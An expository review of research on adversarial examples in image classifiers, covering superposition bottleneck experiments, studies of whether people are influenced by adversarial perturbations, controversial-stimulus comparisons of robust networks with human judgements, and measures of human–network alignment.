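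Image classifiers meet one condition for the theory that the arrangement of classes determines whether perturbations transfer. On CIFAR-10, networks trained from different starting weights arranged the classes in similar ways, placing "cat" closer to "dog", for example. But when Stevinson and colleagues started with a network already trained on millions of other photographs, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to 100%, and the order of the classes varied at random from run to run. If the theory is right, perturbations should transfer poorly between such networks, and checking this would be a useful test.

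### Interference in image classifiers

To test the theory on photographs, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer, or bottleneck, just before the logits of a vision transformer. They used the directions of the classes in this layer to predict how an attack that changes "truck" to "car" should affect the evidence for the other eight CIFAR-10 classes. They excluded the original and new classes because the attack is bound to affect those. They then correlated the prediction with the perturbation's actual effect. The table shows how the results changed with the width of the bottleneck. PGD had a budget of 2/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

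| Width of bottleneck | Average overlap between classes | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, common distortions | Accuracy, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.16 as the bottleneck widened, which the theory predicts. It also fell on the other three data sets, though less on those with more classes, such as CIFAR-100 (from 0.61 to 0.34). A 50-layer ResNet and a third architecture showed the same trend. In narrow bottlenecks, then, the arrangement of classes largely determines which other classes an attack affects.

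The high correlation in the narrowest bottleneck is not very surprising, because all ten logits there depend on just two numbers. Any movement from "truck" towards "car" has to change the other logits in much the same way. In the widest bottleneck, if the ten directions are about equally far apart, the formula predicts almost no effect on the other classes, so there is little change to correlate.

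The last layers of ordinary classifiers usually have far more dimensions than there are classes, but the classifiers may not use them all. Stevinson and colleagues increased the penalty on large weights in a transformer with 384 dimensions and no bottleneck. The number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Superposition could therefore matter even in a network that appears to have plenty of dimensions.

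The last column of the table is harder to reconcile with the idea that superposition is the main cause. Widening the bottleneck from 2 to 10 reduced the overlap by four fifths, but accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5% to 13.8%. It fell from 20% to 15% as a share of the images that the network classified correctly without an attack. Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that the vulnerability isn't just a result of lower capacity, because accuracy on common distortions rises with the width. But removing most of the interference between classes left these networks about as vulnerable to attack as before.

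### A sufficient cause

In the artificial task, attacks succeeded with compression and failed without it, which shows that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. The task does not show that superposition is necessary, and Stevinson and colleagues don't claim that it is. An attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change to the input, so if a network has several weaknesses, removing one may barely improve its robustness.

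Adversarial examples can also arise without superposition. The classifier that uses the sign of a + 10b has two input values and a single score, so it doesn't have to store more features than it has dimensions, yet a small change in b can fool it. In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, the patterns are at right angles and each has its own dimension, but training still mixes them in the weights. Dense mixtures and superposition both make a reading depend slightly on many unrelated features, but adding dimensions would remove only the interference caused by having too few.

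In an ordinary network, much of the interference may occur in earlier layers, between features that nobody has identified. The bottleneck experiments measured only the overlap between classes at the end of the network, so a wide bottleneck could remove that overlap without removing the earlier interference. This might explain why the transformers remained fragile, but their fragility could equally have another cause.

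The theory also explains the direction of a perturbation better than its size. The attacker in the artificial task changes the evidence for each class directly, but an attacker working on a photograph can change only pixels. Interference between features doesn't explain why changing pixels by 2 steps out of 255 activates features enough to alter the answer. Many small contributions may add up, as in the linear explanation, or earlier layers may amplify them. To find out how much superposition contributes, researchers would have to reduce it throughout an ordinary network without otherwise changing the training, and measure robust accuracy.

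## 2018 to 2026: People and networks tested on the same images

Most theories of adversarial examples, like the definition itself, assume that people don't respond to the small changes that fool networks. From 2018, researchers tested this assumption by showing people the altered images and recording their answers. People do respond, though usually only slightly, and researchers disagree about how similar this response is to a network's.

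### A glimpse of an altered photograph

PGD needs gradients, which nobody can compute for a person. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, relied on transfer instead. They made each perturbation against ten convolutional networks at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool one that wasn't used to make it. They also added a layer that blurs the image as the eye does, more strongly away from the centre of gaze, so that the perturbations could not rely on detail people can't see.

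Thirty-eight people then saw photographs for about 63 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns that cut short their processing of the image. They chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The perturbation changed pixel values by up to 32 steps out of 255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. It was noticeable, but people with unlimited time generally still named the original class. As a control, the same people saw photographs with the perturbation flipped upside down, which kept its strength but misaligned it with the picture. The perturbations fooled two networks that had not been used to find them 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped versions changed fewer than 1.5% of those networks' answers.

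People made more errors when the perturbation was upright than when it was flipped. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be the same experiment and reports that the error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval). Most people did up to three tasks, and accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in 61 of the 91 combinations of person and task.

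More errors could mean only that the perturbation makes the image harder to recognize. To rule this out, Elsayed and colleagues perturbed photographs of something else, such as an airplane, towards "dog" or "cat" and asked people to choose between those two labels. People chose the intended label more than half the time in all three pairs of classes. The bias was clear in quick answers but not statistically significant in slow ones.

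Some errors in the main experiment may still have occurred because the perturbation degraded the pictures. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog task with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one. They acknowledge that the upright version may cover parts of the picture that people need to identify the animal.

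Elsayed and colleagues suggest that a glimpse leaves the brain no time to use its feedback connections, which their networks lacked, and that these connections may protect people who look for longer. They also mention that people may stay vulnerable however long they look, but to perturbations that a search on networks without feedback can't find.

### Guessing the network's answer

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight online experiments with 1,800 people to test whether humans can work out what a network mistook an image for. In most experiments, participants were told that a machine had labeled each picture and tried to guess the label. Many of the pictures were the evolved fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues.

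Zhou and Firestone mainly reported the share of people who matched the network more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) instead reports how often the average person matched it. The table shows both measures.

| Images and choice of answers | Expected from guessing | Average match with the network | People above chance |
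|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns, network's label or a random one | 50% | 74.2% | 98% |
| Evolved patterns, network's first or second choice | 50% | 61.6% | 91% |
| Evolved patterns, 48 labels | 2.1% | 10.1% | 88% |
| The same, but people answered "What is this?" | 2.1% | 10.0% | 90% |
| Patterns like television static, 8 images | 12.5% | 29.0% | 81% |
| Altered handwritten digits, 9 labels | 11.1% | 16.0% | 89% |
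| Photographs with a small altered patch, 2 labels | 50% | 73.5% | 87% |
| Objects with an altered surface, 2 labels | 50% | 59.6% | 83% |

The last column makes the agreement look much stronger than it is. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone who guesses will match the network once on average, so people with two or more matches were counted as above chance, as were half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that this method would count 45% of blindfolded people as agreeing with the network. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on even half of the images.

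The averages are still above chance in every row. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people use crude cues to eliminate labels. For example, a network classified an image with a bright orange curve as a volcano with more than 99% confidence. If the other labels are random, "volcano" may be the only one that suits an orange curve. The researchers took ten of the images and offered alternative labels that also fitted, which for the volcano image were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". The average match fell from 49.8% with random alternatives to 28.5%, where guessing would give 25%.

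The researchers chose tempting rival labels by eye, so the low score isn't a neutral measure of how differently people and networks see. It does show that colours and simple shapes are enough to produce most of the agreement on these images. The network also had those rivals among its thousand classes, but still chose "volcano" with near certainty.

Agreement also depended heavily on the image. For ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues compared the evolved image that people had judged most like the class with the one they had judged least like it. People matched the network well above chance on the most similar images and below chance on the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both. When the researchers generated new static-like images for two ImageNet networks, people did no better than chance on any of them. Choosing images that at least nine of ten networks classified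 the same way did not help either. When the alternative labels were also tempting, people again chose the networks' label less often than they would have by guessing.

Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this objection. They distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. A cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one, but a classifier has to give the nearest label on its list, so its answer can't show the difference. They also point out that people may not see a gibbon in the altered panda image because of the limits of their eyes or the screen, since the change is often too small to alter any displayed pixel. Dujmović and colleagues reply that other attacks change an object's colour or pose, and that people see these changes clearly but disregard them.

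### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues tested perturbations of the usual size on people who could look for as long as they liked, which neither approach had done. People saw two versions of the same photograph, such as one of an omelette, and chose the version that looked more like a cat. The photograph itself gives no reason to prefer either version, so even a faint influence from the perturbation could show up in the answers. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments, with pixel values changed by up to 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255.

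In one experiment, people compared two images of a cat, one perturbed to make the networks more likely to classify it as a cat and the other to make them less likely. People might have picked the sharper picture. Another experiment compared a perturbation towards "cat" with its mirror image, but people could still have chosen by how distorted each picture looked. The most convincing experiment perturbed one version of an image towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked sometimes for the more cat-like image and sometimes for the more truck-like one. People's answers changed with the question, which a preference for the better-looking picture can't explain.

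In all three experiments, people chose as the networks predicted more often than chance, on average by 3 to 5 percentage points in the experiment with cats and 5 to 7 points in the other two. The effect grew with the size of the perturbation but was detectable even at 2 steps out of 255.

At that size, people in the experiment with two target classes gave the predicted answer 52% of the time, while a network that was not used in the search gave it 85.3% of the time. If each perturbation either decided the answer or left it to a coin toss, perturbations would have decided about 4% of the people's answers and 71% of the network's. The people's average was also only 0.18 standard deviations above 50%, a small difference compared with the variation between people. If their scores followed a normal distribution, about 57% of people would have scored above 50%.

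The perturbations tended to influence people more on image pairs that an outside network also responded to strongly, though the correlations were only 0.13 to 0.29. People also judged perturbations made with vision transformers to be more like the target class than those made with convolutional networks, choosing them 10 to 13 points more often than chance. The transformer perturbations followed the edges in the photograph more closely. Since perturbations from both kinds of network influenced people, Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that the shared sensitivity comes from subtle regularities in natural images rather than from a resemblance between convolutional networks and the brain.

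Perturbations made against several networks may affect people more because they contain more of what the networks share. This would fit the evidence that perturbations contain patterns people can recognise. Menn and colleagues needed 270 networks to make those patterns visible, and Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations looked less like the target class when they used fewer networks.

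However, influencing people's choices more often than chance is a much weaker effect than making them see what a network sees. People who call one omelette more cat-like than another still see two omelettes, and people made few errors when naming single images perturbed by 16 steps. People may register the same faint patterns as a network but give them so little weight that the patterns affect their choices only when everything else is equal. Buckner asked whether people who could recognise such features would use them to categorise things. These experiments suggest that people do so very little when a photograph clearly shows something else.

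### Effects in visual cortex

Brain scans can show a response to perturbations that don't change a person's answers. In *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019) scanned 14 people as they viewed 48 pictures in their original form, with adversarial perturbations or with random noise. The activity patterns for adversarial and random noise differed slightly but significantly, yet people categorised the altered pictures as well as the originals. They only had to say whether successive pictures both showed living things or both showed objects, so the task could not have revealed confusion between two animals.

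Recordings from monkey neurons allow more direct tests. Veerabadran and colleagues describe work from 2020 in which Yuan and colleagues trained a network to predict the activity of neurons that respond to faces, then used it to alter images. Monkeys and people both responded to the changes as predicted, but the changes were easy to see.

In 2022, Guo and colleagues looked for small changes to images that alter the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, the part of a monkey's brain most closely tied to recognising objects. They reported that the neurons were about as sensitive as the units in robust networks. Primates may recognise objects reliably because the brain combines many neurons whose individual responses are easy to disturb, rather than because each neuron responds reliably.

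In 2023, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo showed people images perturbed using either standard or robust networks. Perturbations made with robust networks often changed which class people reported, and could move their answers towards a chosen class, while perturbations of the same size made with standard networks had little effect. The perturbations again had modest norms, so people's answers are less stable under changes of this size than researchers had assumed. The result is consistent with the finding that people can interpret the gradients of robust networks.

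### Why steering does not show that boundaries agree

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, argue that a partial match between two systems is enough for one to steer the other, so steering doesn't show that robust networks divide images into classes much as people do.

Suppose each image consists of two values, a and b. People call it a dog if a is above zero, and a network classifies it as a dog if a + b is above zero. A search for changes that make the network output "dog" raises both values equally. If it continues far enough, a rises above zero and people also see a dog. Changes found using the network can therefore make people see a dog in any image, but the two rules still differ. For example, an image with a = 1 and b = −2 is a dog to people but not to the network. If images are spread evenly in all directions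 around zero, the rules disagree about a quarter of them.

Steering tests whether a change that affects the network also affects people. It starts from an image that people and the network both classify correctly and changes it in a direction determined by the network, so it may never reach the images on which they disagree. Metamers have a similar limit, since they test only whether people recognise images that are equivalent to a photograph for the network.

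### Images built to divide two networks

A controversial stimulus is an image built so that two classifiers confidently give it different labels. Any person's label must therefore differ from at least one of theirs. In 2020, Golan and colleagues made such images for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 by changing pixels directly. When a robust network and a standard one gave different labels, people tended to choose the robust network's label. Images made for two robust networks were often unrecognisable, which made people's answers hard to interpret.

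Reznik and colleagues avoided this problem by searching among the outputs of the image generator BigGAN. They used four robust ImageNet networks, two convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). Their robust accuracy at 4/255 ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%. For two networks f and g and two different classes A and B, the search looked for an image x with a low value of

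−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x).

This is close to zero only when f's probability for A and g's probability for B are both close to 1. The search adjusted 130 numbers that control the generator. Of these, 128 determine the general content of the image, and two set how much of each class the generator mixes in. The search method is a form of simulated evolution that tries many settings and concentrates on the best ones. It doesn't use gradients, so misleading gradients can't make it fail.

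The researchers used eight easily distinguished classes, such as lion, race car and container ship. They kept the three most controversial images for each combination of the six network pairs and 56 ordered class pairs, or 1,008 images in all. Sixty people each viewed 168 images online without a time limit, chose between the two classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Each image received ten judgements.

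Each network predicted a single person's choice about as well as a coin toss on the images built against it. The scores were 51.3% for ResNet-101, 50.8% for ConvNeXt-L, 49.3% for Swin-L and 48.6% for ViT-B. The majority view of the other nine people who saw an image predicted the same choices with 85.0% to 86.8% accuracy, so the images had some meaning for people. When people said they were certain, the majority view predicted their choices 92.6% to 93.5% of the time, while the networks scored 48.0% to 52.6%.

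The design forces the average of the four scores to be about 50%, because people choose between two networks' answers for every image, and each choice matches exactly one of the networks. A single network could still have scored much higher if the others had scored lower. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who follow one network's probabilities, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. The actual result shows that none of the four was clearly closer to people than the others, but it can't show how far all four are from people.

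The same toy model shows how good classifiers can score at chance on images where they disagree. A second network calls an image a dog if a − b is above zero. Like the first network, it agrees with people on three quarters of all images. The two networks disagree only when b is larger than a, ignoring signs. On those images, a is equally likely to be positive or negative, so people agree with each network exactly half the time.

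### Networks that the images were not built against

The comparison is fairer with networks that were not used in the search. Each of the four networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images built against two other networks. Reznik and colleagues then tested 17 more robust networks from RobustBench on all 1,008 images.

| Pairs compared on all 1,008 images | Average agreement |
|---|---|
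| Two people | 81.3% |
| One of the 17 networks and a person | 67.3% |
| Two of the 17 networks | 67.2% |

The gap of 14 percentage points between the first two rows is statistically significant (95% interval 11.9 to 16.0). Guessing would give 50% agreement, and the networks' agreement with people exceeded that level by a little over half as much as people's agreement with each other did. Comparing individuals with individuals matters because the majority answer of nine people averages out personal quirks and is easier to agree with than any one person's answer.

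Another measure gives more weight to images on which both people and the network are confident. It runs from −1 to 1, and a value near zero means no systematic match. The 17 networks scored between 0.28 and 0.52 against people, while people scored 0.74 or higher against one another. So the difference isn't limited to images on which everyone is close to guessing.

Among the 17 networks, the more robust ones did not agree noticeably better with people, nor did the larger or more accurate ones, but with so few networks only a fairly strong link would have shown up. Reznik and colleagues' explanation for the robustness result is that adversarial training controls a network's answers only near the training photographs, and the generated images can lie further away.

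### Hard images, two answers and one generator

These percentages apply to images that the researchers selected because robust networks disagreed about them. On ordinary photographs, people and good networks would almost always agree that a lion isn't a race car. Even a network that wasn't used in the selection can agree with people less often on the selected images than it does in general. If a third network in the toy model uses a + c, and all three values follow the same normal distribution, it agrees with people on 75% of all images but on only 67% of those on which the first two networks disagree. The closeness to the measured 67.3% is a coincidence, because the toy model's weights are arbitrary.

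The selection was also one-sided, since nobody searched for images on which two people would disagree. Reznik and colleagues cite Kriegeskorte's suggestion that each person may have their own hidden weaknesses. If that is right, some of the 81.3% agreement between people is due to how the images were chosen.

Limiting people to two answers hides other disagreements. Someone who sees a strange blue shape has to call it an indigo bird or a container ship, even if neither seems right. The confidence ratings help, because someone who says "certain" probably sees one of the two. For the networks, the researchers likewise compared only the logits for those two classes, though a third class might have had a higher logit than either.

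Using BigGAN also affects the results, because it can generate blends of two classes that no camera would record. There is no reason to expect networks trained only on photographs to classify these blends as people do, although people agreed about them without having trained on them either. Another generator might produce different kinds of ambiguity and a different gap between people and networks.

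All 21 networks had adversarial training, so the study doesn't show whether that training brought them closer to people. Golan and colleagues' earlier results on small images suggest that it did. Both findings can be true, because adversarially trained networks can be closer to people than standard networks are and still agree with people much less than people agree with each other.

### Different measures of likeness

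Researchers use "alignment" for several kinds of resemblance between people and networks, and a network can score well on one measure and poorly on another.

| Measure | What it captures | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Influence of a perturbation | Whether a change that moves a network also moves people | Whether people still see the original class |
| Agreement on controversial stimuli | Whether people and a network put difficult images in the same class | Whether they use the same cues |
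| Neural alignment | Whether activity in a network resembles recordings from visual cortex | Whether their final answers agree |
| Error consistency | Whether two systems fail on the same images | Whether they give the same wrong answers |
| Misclassification agreement | Whether two systems give the same wrong answer when both fail | Whether they tend to fail on the same images |

Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether networks that resemble people more are also harder to fool. They took 118 networks from Brain-Score, a public collection of 106 tests that compare networks with primate vision. The tests cover recordings from visual cortex, people's answers, and performance on distorted or unusual images. They attacked the networks with AutoAttack at budgets of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 step out of 255. The largest is a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget,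 because the researchers wanted the networks' accuracies to differ rather than all fall to zero.

The average scores predicted robustness poorly. Neural alignment accounted for at most 13% of the variation in robust accuracy (a correlation of about 0.36). Similarity to people's behaviour accounted for 7.1% at the smallest perturbation budget and was not significantly related to robust accuracy at the larger ones. Performance on the distorted or unusual images was the best predictor, accounting for up to 27%.

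Some individual tests were much more closely linked to robustness. Networks tended to be more robust if their activations matched the responses of early visual areas to natural textures, or if they classified by shape in cue-conflict tests. Hoak and colleagues describe all of these as measures of selectivity for texture, although the cue-conflict scores they name rise with a preference for shape. The cue-conflict result adds some support to the idea that networks that use shape more tend to be more robust. But the researchers calculated more than 300 correlations, and with that many, a few will be large by chance. The networks also differed in design and training, so the correlations can't show that using shape made any of them robust.

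Comparing errors avoids the need for an attack. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used answers that people had given to photographs with visible distortions such as noise, blur and low contrast. Two systems with high accuracy will agree on most images even if they have nothing else in common, so error consistency corrects for this:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

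where agreement means that both are right or both are wrong. If two systems are each right on 80% of images and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, their error consistency is 0.5.

Amounts of blur and noise aren't directly comparable, so Xu and colleagues graded 65 distortions by how much they lowered people's accuracy. They set aside the most severe distortions, under which people could only guess and their errors had no pattern for a network to match. They also compared how similar each network was to people with how similar people were to each other, because it would be unreasonable to expect a network to predict errors that people don't share.

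Under moderate distortions, convolutional networks made more human-like errors than vision transformers, even though the transformers were often more accurate, but this order reversed under severe distortions. The convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero under strong blur, as one might expect if they depend on fine detail. Networks trained on images and text, such as CLIP, were the most consistently similar to people at both levels of distortion.

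Overall, no network was nearly as similar to people as people were to each other. The gap was smaller when comparing which wrong answers they gave. Under several moderate distortions, some networks shared people's mistaken labels nearly as often as other people did, so the same misleading cue can evidently lead both to the same wrong class. Xu and colleagues can't say whether design or training explains the differences between kinds of network, because the networks trained with text also learned from different images.
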